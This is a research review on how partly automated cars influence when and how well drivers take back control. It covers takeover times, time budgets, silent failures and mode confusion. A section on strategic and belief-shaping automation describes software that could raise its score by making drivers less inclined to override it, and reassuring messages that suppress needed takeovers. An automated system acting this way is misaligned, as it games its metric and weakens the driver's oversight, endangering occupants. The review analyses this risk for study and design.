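# Automation that influences when drivers take back control

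## What does it mean for automation to shape a takeover?

Partly automated cars can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches, but in some situations they still depend on a human driver to take back control. When and how well the driver does this depends on the road, the driver and the automation. The automation affects the takeover through the forces it applies to the steering wheel, the warnings it gives or omits, its displays and the way it drives. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined these takeovers for about two decades. Some control engineers now write software that predicts the driver's response and chooses the vehicle's actions accordingly.

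*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a driver watching a film as the vehicle nears roadworks unfamiliar to its software. The vehicle asks the driver to stop the film and check the road. The driver glances up quickly and answers, "I'm ready." The glance could mean that the driver has understood the scene or has only done as asked. The answer could come from trust in the vehicle, a wish to be cooperative, or real readiness to drive. The software must now prepare the driver further, request the transfer, or keep control, but the seemingly successful exchange gives it little basis for choosing.

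When the vehicle asks the driver to look up, it also helps produce the glance it records. A driver who looks up unprompted at a blocked lane has probably noticed something, whereas one who looks up on request may only be obeying. The prompted glance is therefore weaker evidence of comprehension, even though a gaze-tracking camera can record both with equal accuracy. Feng's paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, but this point needs little data, because any system that prompts a person and then measures the response is partly measuring the effect of its own prompt.

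### Who has to watch the road

The engineering association SAE International publishes the usual classification of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Takeovers matter most at Levels 2 and 3.

Under partial automation (Level 2), the vehicle steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise throughout by watching the road and the system, correcting the system's mistakes, and doing any driving it leaves undone. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes this role as "You Drive, You Monitor". Under conditional automation (Level 3), the vehicle drives itself within set conditions, such as dense motorway traffic. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which is the vehicle's signal to resume control.

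Being available to take over is a lighter duty than monitoring. SAE International compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 driver must be receptive in this way to takeover requests and to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre, that may occur without a request. After a request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Some Level 3 vehicles can also perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, if the driver does not take over, but the standard requires this ability in every case only from Level 4 upwards.

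At Levels 2 and 3, the automation must switch off immediately when the driver wants it to, whereas at Level 4 and above it may delay. The driver therefore always has the formal power to take control at the levels where takeovers matter most, but the automation can influence whether and when the driver uses that power.

These levels describe the roles a design assigns, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching under Level 2 is still responsible for watching. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAE scheme as the prevalent one today and collects criticisms of it. One is that a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel may be hard to tell from Level 3. This is an obvious route to mode confusion, a mismatch between what drivers think the automation is doing or can do and what is true.

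Changes in the market are making that distinction more important. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade-press report from Autohaus, says Mercedes and BMW are both leaving Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is not offering its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes a new Mercedes system that drives through a city from start to destination but is still Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention and keep both hands on the wheel. Many important takeovers will therefore fall to people supervising a car that does nearly all the driving but may not issue a takeover request when it goes wrong.

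### What the terms mean

Researchers have used basic terms inconsistently. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found inconsistencies in 73 of them. Some authors used "takeover" for the driver's part of the transfer, others for the whole transfer, and others as a synonym for "handover". "Takeover time" has meant both the time available to the driver and the time the driver takes.

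Here a takeover is the driver resuming control of driving from the automation, with or without a request. The handoff is the whole transfer, including the warning, the takeover and stabilising the car afterwards. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the point when the automation can no longer cope. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. If a request comes seven seconds before the automation's limit and the driver first steers three seconds later, the time budget is seven seconds, the takeover time is three, and four seconds remain to deal with whatever is ahead. A silent failure, which comes without warning, leaves no time budget. Takeover times vary with urgency, distraction, experience and the kind of warning.

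Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the driver's expectation that the automation will perform well, while reliance is a behaviour, what the driver actually leaves to the automation. Readiness to take over is separate from both. Feng notes that a driver can happily delegate the driving but be unable to resume it, and that another can distrust the automation but be quite able to step in.

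### A simple rule for taking over

A driver deciding whether to take over has two costs to weigh. Taking over costs effort, attention and perhaps an interrupted film; call this cost c. Leaving the automation in charge costs nothing if it copes and a great deal if it fails and nobody handles the failure; call that loss L. If the driver believes that the automation will fail with probability q, the expected cost of leaving it alone is q × L. A driver who wants to keep expected costs down should take over when

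q × L ≥ c, or equivalently q ≥ c / L.

With L = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is q = 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative, and their units are arbitrary. A realistic threshold for a serious crash would be much lower, because such a crash is far more than five times as bad as an interrupted film.

The driver acts on the believed value of q, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance of failure is 0.3 but the driver believes it is 0.1. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss of 1 from taking over, but the driver estimates it at 0.5 and doesn't take over when they should. If the true chance is 0.05 but the driver believes it is 0.25, the driver takes over needlessly, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.25.

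A driver's belief can also change in the right direction but too slowly. Suppose the true chance of failure rises from zero by 0.05 every second as a car nears roadworks, while the driver's estimate rises half as fast. If the driver takes over when the estimate reaches 0.2, the takeover comes after eight seconds, four seconds later than it would if the estimate were accurate. If the automation fails at six seconds, the driver will not have taken over in time. A calibrated belief, one that matches the automation's real performance in the current situation, avoids all three errors.

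Under this rule, a Level 2 driver has to keep estimating q, while a Level 3 driver can leave most of that work to the vehicle, because a takeover request in effect signals that q has become high. The driver's own estimate still matters if the vehicle fails to issue a request or the driver does not take it seriously.

Real drivers do not do this sum, and the rule also takes for granted that a takeover works once the driver attempts it. The closest measured counterpart is a model from Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. It tracks a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload second by second. Each quantity follows the same kind of equation:

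next value = a × present value + b × task complexity + a constant,

with the numbers fitted separately to each driver. Reliance is a switch. The driver leaves the automation on if trust is above a personal threshold, or perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one. A takeover therefore requires low trust, high perceived risk and a light enough workload all at once.

In Jeevanandam and Jain's model, a driver who trusts the automation enough keeps it on however risky the road feels. Under the q × L rule, by contrast, a severe possible loss can justify taking over even when failure seems unlikely.

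The researchers fitted the model to 16 people, aged 19 to 31, who drove a simulated Level 3 car through a city with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off freely. The model matched several of them well. Trust, perceived risk or both drove most participants' choices, and workload mattered for only one, probably because nobody had a second task. The automation never failed (the true q was zero), so any takeover to guard against failure was needless in hindsight, but the participants had no way of knowing that. The researchers fitted and checked each model on the same drive, so the result supports the idea of personal thresholds but does not show that the model can predict a driver's next takeover.

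### How the automation influences the driver

The most physical channel is steering force. Under shared control, driver and automation act on the steering or pedals at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's intended path through the wheel. A firm pull towards that path makes it harder to steer away, which raises c. The driver may also take the pull as a sign that the path is right, which lowers q. Kim and colleagues note that the SAE levels have little room for this kind of collaboration. Software settings can also affect how hard it is to take over. Many of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed count a driver as having intervened only once steering or braking passes a preset threshold. If a car uses such a threshold to detect an override, a driver's input that takes control from the automation without its request, then a higher threshold means the driver must steer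 or brake harder to get control.

The timing and wording of a takeover request both affect how a driver takes back control. A late request can make a takeover hurried and difficult when an earlier one would have left time to do it calmly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which the request came seven seconds before a collision with something ahead, while the participants were busy with a memory task. Wording affects who drivers think is responsible for the next half minute, as with "please look ahead" and "you can continue reading". Feng warns that software that generates its own phrasing may change the implied certainty or permission just by paraphrasing a message. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on product names, in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained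 "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist".

Displays and explanations mainly affect q. A screen that shows the roadworks as an obstacle the car has detected gives the driver a reason to stay calm, but the reason is sound only if the car can also steer around them. According to Feng, plausible explanations can change a driver's confidence without changing the vehicle's competence. Feng also raises the possibility that good conversation or route advice might lead drivers to trust the car's driving more, but leaves this as a question to investigate.

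Drivers can judge a car's competence from how it drives, without being told anything. A car seems more competent if it slows smoothly well before the cones than if it brakes late. These impressions can mislead, since smooth driving on an easy road reveals little about how well the car will handle a hard one.

Attention reminders act on the driver's state. They usually depend on driver monitoring, which senses gaze, hands or posture to judge attention and readiness. SAE International describes such monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse and over-reliance, and notes that some Level 2 cars can brake to a stop if the driver gives no sign of still supervising. A reminder can get the driver's eyes back on the road, but it is harder to establish whether the driver also understands what is happening, so Feng wants tests to compare prompted behaviour with independent measures of comprehension. In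 one test-track study that Feng cites, conversation with a language model changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but the reported analysis did not establish whether they took over any better.

### Side effects, help and other aims

The same influence on a takeover can have different causes, and often nobody intended it. For example, engineers tune a car to drive smoothly because passengers like comfort, but the smoothness builds trust, and the driver watches less. The simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) supports the last step, finding that higher trust went with less attention to monitoring. Smooth driving affects takeovers even though that effect isn't among the car's objectives.

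In other designs, the automation's influence is meant to help the driver. If the software estimates that a driver absorbed in a film will respond slowly, it can issue the takeover request sooner, lengthening the time budget. It can also give a short advisory before the roadworks, or withhold a question that would distract the driver from the road.

The automation may also influence takeovers for another aim, such as a smoother ride, faster progress or fewer interruptions to automated driving. If a designer scores the software on how seldom drivers override it, the score could be improved by making the automation safer or by making drivers less inclined to intervene. Feng points to a related gap between approval and safety. In one study of passengers negotiating with an automated vehicle, favourable ratings accompanied attempts to get round its refusal to speed.

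In this report, automation acts strategically when it takes the driver's predicted response into account in choosing an action. For example, it might send a slow driver an early takeover request or a nervous driver a soothing message. Strategic automation need not intend to deceive, or have intentions at all. Belief-shaping automation is a narrower category, in which the software chooses actions or messages partly for their effect on what the driver believes about its capability or intent.

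The message alone is often not enough to tell which case applies. With the threshold again at 0.2, a display that reads "Roadworks detected, no action needed" might lower a worried driver's estimate of the chance of failure from 0.25 to 0.1. If the true chance is 0.05, the message spares the driver a needless takeover, but if it is 0.3, the message prevents a takeover that ought to happen.

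## How long do drivers need to take back control?

Software that sends slow drivers an earlier takeover request has to estimate how slow they are. Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, and in a typical experiment drivers take a little under three seconds on average. The difficult cases are drivers far from that average and takeovers that are quick but go badly.

### From the signal to a steady car

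A requested takeover begins with a signal, usually a sound, an icon, a vibration or a combination of these. The driver notices it, stops any other activity, looks at the road, and returns their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. Takeover time runs from the signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. After that, the driver still has to stabilise the car and deal with whatever prompted the request. The steps overlap, so a driver can start steering while still working out what is ahead.

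Researchers need a rule for what counts as a deliberate takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) describe the usual rule as the steering wheel turning more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moving more than 10% of its travel. They prefer this to timing the hands' return to the wheel, which varies little between situations and seems to be largely reflex. Other researchers use different endpoints. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, for example, measures the time until the driver presses a "takeover" button. Two experiments can therefore report different takeover times for the same behaviour.

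Even under the stricter rule, 2 degrees of steering shows only that the driver turned the wheel. The driver may have seen the obstacle and chosen a way around it, or may have grabbed the wheel because a buzzer went off. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 40 drivers in a simulator whose automation switched off near an S-shaped bend. A sound and an icon announced the switch-off, and the drivers had to take over and stay in their lane. In 69% of cases drivers unintentionally left the lane, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. Most (78%) first accelerated and steered instead of braking, and about a third of those later remembered braking. Half the participants said they never saw the icon.

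All of those drivers could have recorded a respectable takeover time. The researchers call their results preliminary because the sample was small, but others have also found that quick takeovers can be poor ones. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, summarised by NRSO, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration and more wandering in the lane. Urgency probably explains part of this, since drivers in an emergency react faster and handle the car more roughly. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also cite evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

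### Seconds in the simulator, seconds on the road

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest set of measurements. It collects 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment in which the car counted down for 60 seconds before giving up control, so it is less alarming than it looks. Near the short end, participants in another experiment took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

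Each of the 520 figures is an average, so their range is a poor guide to how slow one driver can be. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) looked at individual drivers in conditions that didn't require a quick response. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to EE World, and those busy with a secondary task were slower and more variable.

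Takeover times measured on roads are much shorter. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi examined tests of automated cars in California from 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, the data covered 1,143 takeovers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds depending on the manufacturer. Liang and colleagues put the overall average at 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis.

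Simulators may make people somewhat slower to take back control. Participants who know that no crash can hurt them have less reason to hurry, and people may underestimate speed in a virtual scene. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* acknowledges the problem with judging speed, but cites other work in which motion simulators and real cars gave comparable results. The California drivers also differed from the simulator participants in so many other ways that comparing the two groups can't isolate the simulator's effect.

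Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed 652 takeovers after system failures in Google and Mercedes-Benz test cars. Drivers at both companies took about 0.83 seconds on average. They had passed rigorous training, stayed constantly alert and had instructions to take control whenever they felt they should. All but 13 of the takeovers happened on streets rather than highways, whereas half of the experiments whose speeds Liang and colleagues list had cars going at 100 km/h or more. The companies timed the interval from the alert until the driver "assumed manual control", a looser endpoint than 2 degrees of steering.

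Even these professionals reacted more slowly as they covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. Dixit and colleagues also expected owners to be slower than test drivers, since earlier research had found that people take about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own car. The road average is best treated as the reaction time of a trained driver who is watching closely. Zhang and colleagues' data include only five studies in real cars, so nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary owners. Simulator results are a more reliable guide to what makes drivers slower or faster than to exact times.

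### What changes the time

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so each pair had the same participants, equipment and definition of takeover time. The table gives the average difference for each comparison.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
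| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Takeover request, against no request | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
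| Eyes closed, against alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic, against an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Request the driver could anticipate, against one they could not | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |

The time budget has the largest significant effect on takeover time, with drivers taking longer when they have more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. Almost everyone moves as fast as they can when two lorries are blocking the lane five seconds ahead, but a sensible driver who has half a minute checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat. A long takeover time can therefore be a sign of care, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a short one as a design goal.

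Secondary tasks slow drivers mostly by occupying their hands. Holding a device adds over four times as much delay as a visual task without one, and in one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and process the request. Cognitive load had no clear effect on the average takeover time. A driver deep in thought can still move the wheel promptly, but may steer less well afterwards.

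Whether drivers get a signal to take back control matters more than which kind they get, except that a purely visual signal works poorly for someone who is looking at something else. Once a request includes sound or vibration, refining it further makes little difference. For instance, signals that pointed towards the hazard did not change the average takeover time, though they might still help the driver choose the right manoeuvre.

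Experiments have produced mixed results on whether traffic affects how long drivers need to take back control. In one experiment tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because they checked the neighbouring lanes before moving. Zhang and colleagues note two other experiments that found an effect of traffic complexity and one that did not.

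Findings on age conflict even more. In the traffic experiment above, older drivers were about as quick as young ones. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues report, where drivers were reading before the request, older people took 4.33 seconds and younger people 3.61. Favaro and colleagues found that their over-55s kept the car closest to its lane. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect across the six studies that compared age groups. Older people react more slowly in laboratory tests, but they may also drive more cautiously or become less absorbed in a secondary task, and takeover times don't separate these effects.

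The published average takeover times are likely to be too short for drivers who rarely get a takeover request. Participants responded a second faster the second time, and 92 of the 129 studies had the same people drive in several conditions. Someone who buys a Level 3 car may go months without a request. When one comes, that driver is like a participant on the first trial, but probably expects the request less, because the participant has come to a laboratory for a study of takeovers.

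### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

Takeover times have a skewed distribution, with most clustered at the short end and a few much longer. No one can respond in less than a few tenths of a second, but there is no comparable limit on how long a person can take.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, has this shape. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to resemble the published averages. The other figures follow:

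- mean = 2.5 × e^(0.5²/2) ≈ 2.8 seconds
- 95th percentile = 2.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7 seconds
- 99th percentile = 2.5 × e^(2.326 × 0.5) ≈ 8.0 seconds

If a designer sets the time budget at the mean takeover time of 2.8 seconds, about 40% of drivers won't have enough time even to touch the controls. One driver in a hundred needs nearly three times the mean. A large fleet issues many takeover requests a day, so responses this slow will occur often.

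The time budget must also leave drivers enough time after taking over to avoid whatever is ahead. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which four seconds after the takeover was the shortest margin that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen rate. If every driver in the example needs those four seconds, a seven-second budget works only for people who take over within three seconds, and about 36% do not. Covering 99% of drivers takes a budget of 12 seconds. At 120 km/h the car travels 400 metres in that time, so its sensors would have to recognise the problem from that far away. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising investment in longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles over inventing new kinds of warning.

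Distraction delays the slowest drivers by more than the change in the average suggests. If a secondary task raises the median in the example from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds and the shape of the distribution stays the same, the 99th percentile rises by more than three seconds, from 8.0 to 11.2. The pattern in real data is somewhat similar. Across the conditions Zhang and colleagues collected, a higher average went with a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82).

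The true tail of response times may be longer still, because the average leaves out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish which time budget is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

Most experiments give drivers a fixed time budget, most often seven seconds. Based on these experiments, researchers recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they tested different situations and partly because they disagree about what a good takeover is. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Regulators also set minimum times, which are covered later with the other rules.

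Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed number will do, and they suggest that the car calculate one for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The prediction of takeover time would draw on the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and perhaps their past behaviour. The buffer added to it allows for errors in the prediction and for the manoeuvre itself. To get an idea of the buffer's size, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten earlier studies. The buffers averaged 6.0 seconds and the takeover times 2.65 seconds, so most of a good time budget is for what happens after the driver's first input.

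They expect the outcome to follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the takeover time, the driver panics or crashes. More time helps a great deal at first, then less, because a driver who already understands the situation on the road gains nothing from it. Past the peak, the outcome slowly worsens, because a request that comes long before drivers can see a reason for it is inconvenient, and they may ignore it as a false alarm.

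The rising half of this curve is well supported, but the falling half is much less so. Liang and colleagues present the relation as qualitative and call for experiments to measure it. Of the nine studies in their table that compared several time budgets, six recommended the longest one they tested. An experiment that stops at seven or eight seconds can't locate a peak beyond that. The decline also depends on counting comfort and efficiency as part of the outcome, since Liang and colleagues expect safety to stay high.

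An adaptive budget is a clear case of strategic automation because two people approaching the same roadworks in the same model of car could get different warnings. The budget also changes the behaviour that the car's software is meant to predict. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' table, drivers given 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. Software that had only given a driver three seconds would record takeovers of about two seconds and could classify the driver as fast. It might then keep giving short budgets, the driver would keep hurrying, and the records would seem to confirm the classification. Designers who knew about this effect could avoid the problem by including the budget in the prediction.

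Suppose the prediction is wrong. If the car expects a driver to take 2.5 seconds and adds a four-second buffer, the budget is 6.5 seconds. A driver who actually takes 5.7 seconds has only 0.8 left to avoid the obstacle. If the car instead expects 5.7 seconds and the driver takes 2.5, the budget is 9.7 seconds and 7.2 are left over, which is mildly annoying. Designers should therefore lean towards long budgets when the prediction is uncertain, but only up to a point, because drivers who have had many premature requests may respond slowly to an urgent one.

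How often would predictions be wrong? Sun and colleagues cite one system, DeepTake, that classified drivers' intention, timing and quality of takeover with 83% to 96% accuracy. They also cite an attempt to tell good control from bad within a three-second window that reached an F1 score of only 64%. (F1 combines the share of cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100% is perfect.)

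Their own model is meant to improve on this by estimating three of the driver's limitations: how blurred their sense of distance is, how strongly they react to something approaching fast, and how long their decisions take to reach the controls. It starts with many possible values for these quantities, simulates how a driver with each set of values would steer, and gives more weight to those that match what the real driver is doing. In a full-scale simulator, this version warned of hazardous takeovers earlier than one that did not adapt, but the 41 participants were all 20 to 35 years old and came from a local university. A more fundamental limitation is that the model learns from the driver's steering and braking after the handoff has begun, which is in time for the car to help with an unsafe manoeuvre but too late to decide when to send the request.

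### When no request comes

In a silent failure, unlike the cases discussed so far, the automation doesn't detect the problem, so the driver has to notice it as well as respond to it. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) lists silent failures among the factors that significantly influence takeover time. Because there is no signal to the driver, these experiments have to measure takeover time from the moment something goes wrong.

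The most direct evidence from a public road comes from *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*. BMW engineers Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat, who had separate pedals, could make the car drift towards the hard shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent warning and, later, one without. Among the 18 drivers whose videos were available, reaction times ranged from 0.417 to 1.435 seconds and were significantly longer without the warning. Everyone steered back, although in several cases a wheel crossed the line, and some drivers reacted so strongly that the safety driver helped to steady the car.

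The unwarned drift always came second, which leaves the size of the warning's effect uncertain. Practice should have made drivers faster by then, so the warning may speed drivers up more than the experiment showed. But the first drift may have taught them to expect a warning, which would have slowed them when none came.

Drivers needed to respond this quickly to stay in their lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on either side. If it drifts sideways at 0.6 metres per second, it reaches the line in 1.5 seconds, barely longer than the slowest driver took to react. The engineers triggered drifts only when the driver was attentive and the space beside the car was clear. A driver looking at a phone would react later, with no warning from the car. Some displays, discussed later under design, may help drivers notice a silent failure sooner.

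Silent failures also happen when no experimenter has staged them. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two Level 2 cars on a closed track into sharp curves and towards stationary obstacles. They modelled the tests on two real crashes in which the car had given no warning. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run, although both scenarios can require the driver to step in. The cars did give other warnings in some runs. The researchers conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. These figures come from two experienced drivers who knew the test plan and followed rules about when to intervene, so a surprised driver could well need longer.

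Witt and colleagues interviewed their participants afterwards and found that some believed the system was responsible for the driving, or that it would always warn them early if they had to act. These participants had grabbed the wheel as quickly as the others. Their beliefs did no harm in the test, which began only when they were watching the road, but a driver who relies on a warning has reason to look away, even if the system never gives one.

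## Why do drivers mistake what the automation is doing?

The Phoenix drivers who counted on an early warning knew that the car was steering, but they were wrong about what it would do if the steering failed. Other drivers think the car is still steering after it has stopped doing so. Both mistakes are forms of mode confusion, which researchers first studied in airline pilots.

### From the cockpit to the car

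An airliner's autopilot has separate modes for climbing, cruising and approaching a runway, and it can switch between them as conditions change. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives the example of a pilot who assumes that the autopilot is managing the altitude when it has moved to another mode. The autopilot is working as designed, but the pilot expects it to do something else.

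Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, trace the idea of mode awareness through two aviation sources. In 1989, Wiener listed the questions that automation raises: what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In 1995, Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, described mode awareness as knowing which automation is active, how well it performs and what it leaves for the person to do.

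Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but most drivers get no training in them. Early research on cars studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead. In a 2003 simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues, some participants predicted that the car would not accelerate even though the cruise control was on.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe similar problems with Level 2 cars on real roads. Endsley recorded her own experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The automation lever was directly below the turn-signal lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. Wilson and colleagues rode with people who believed their Tesla was steering when it was controlling only its speed, or nothing at all. These drivers often learned of their mistake from a researcher or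 from the car's odd behavior, rather than from the display. Banks and colleagues saw frequent confusion even in alert drivers who wanted to stay in control. These episodes show that the mistake is common, but none led to a hazard, so they don't show how often it causes harm.

### Which mode is on, and what it can do

In 1986, Monk distinguished knowing what the modes do from knowing which one is active. A driver can fully understand lane centring and still not notice that it has switched off. Another driver can see from the display that it is on but wrongly believe that it will steer around a parked lorry.

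Under the earlier rule for taking over, doubt about the mode can matter far more than doubt about performance. Suppose a driver is 90% sure that lane centring is on, and thinks that when it is on it fails in a given bend 1% of the time. The driver's estimate of the chance that the car won't steer round the bend is then

q = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

Nearly all of this value comes from the driver's 10% doubt about the mode. The value is still below the illustrative threshold of 0.2, so the driver does not take over steering. If lane centring is actually off, the true value is 1. For the driver, this is much like a silent failure, although no part of the car has failed.

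Van der Ploeg and colleagues give three causes of mode confusion, which often occur together:

- **Wrong perception of what the car is doing.** The car slows on a hill, and the driver thinks the cruise control is reacting to traffic ahead.
- **Wrong knowledge of how the system works.** The driver believes that automatic emergency braking reacts to every obstacle, when it reacts only to vehicles.
- **Wrong reading of the safety implications.** The driver doesn't realise that the system may switch off unexpectedly, and that this is why it needs hands on the wheel.

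All three occurred when the TNO researchers drove a BMW 740d around Düsseldorf. The car has a hands-free Level 2 mode and a Level 3 mode for motorway queues. Based on the manual, the researchers expected the hands-free mode to switch on automatically in suitable conditions. Instead, the car displayed "ready" and switched the mode on only when the driver let go of the wheel.

The mistake happened at Level 3. Seconds after a driver switched the mode on, the queue ahead pulled away and the car issued a takeover request. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor and thought he had taken over, but the car did not respond and Level 3 stayed on, because his hands were touching the wheel without gripping it. The international rules for these systems let the accelerator end Level 3 driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel.

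On another drive, the car announced that Level 3 was "ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took this for a preliminary reminder, and the abrupt takeover request that followed surprised him. He was watching the road and responded promptly, but someone looking at a phone might have counted on more time. These single incidents from a few test drives show how drivers can go wrong, but not how often they do.

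Many regular users seem to misjudge the safety implications. Carrier Management reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed 600 of them. In the survey, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% who used Tesla's Autopilot and 12% who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. All three are Level 2 systems.

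### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

Few people have driven a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3, so Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, imitated one. They put 16 daily commuters in a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg with an 80 km/h speed limit. Level 2 was Volvo's real Pilot Assist. For Level 3, a person hidden in the back seat drove the car while a colleague operated the display. The participants all had adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and the researchers explained both modes before the roughly 45-minute drive.

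| Error | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off Level 2 without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Trying to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 or 15 |
| Taking hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Not knowing the mode after leaving Level 3 | 3 | 3 |

The double entry is there because the paper's text gives four drivers but its table gives fifteen. Four is more likely, because a companion paper on the same drives (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025, in *Mind Over Matter*) puts these attempts in a broader class of needless or inappropriate actions and reports only five people who made any error in that class. The companion paper gives a total of 64 errors because it sorts them differently. It adds no new participants, so the two papers report one study of 16 people.

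The drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or held the accelerator down too long. For a while, they kept supervising the automation as if it were still on. When they noticed that the assistance had stopped, they didn't know why, and some accidentally switched it off again later.

After Level 3, the car always returned to manual driving. Two of the three confused drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which had been on before. All three cases came at the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that one experience was enough to correct the belief. But these participants got their next request within minutes, whereas a car owner may have forgotten the lesson before the next one.

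The hands-off cases are harder to interpret. Some drivers may have mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, while others may have carried the habit over from Level 3. In two of the eleven cases, the driver's hands hovered by the wheel, as if testing what the car could do. Keeping hands on the wheel at Level 3 is harmless in itself and may only reflect distrust, so the error total overstates the danger.

Two drivers missed a takeover in a way that resembles the BMW case. When the request came, they adjusted their grip on the wheel because they thought they had been holding it wrongly, but they needed to press two buttons to take over. The experiment's design partly explains this error, since the researchers had forbidden participants to leave Level 3 by steering or braking because a hidden driver was at the controls.

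### What a driver's own input switches off

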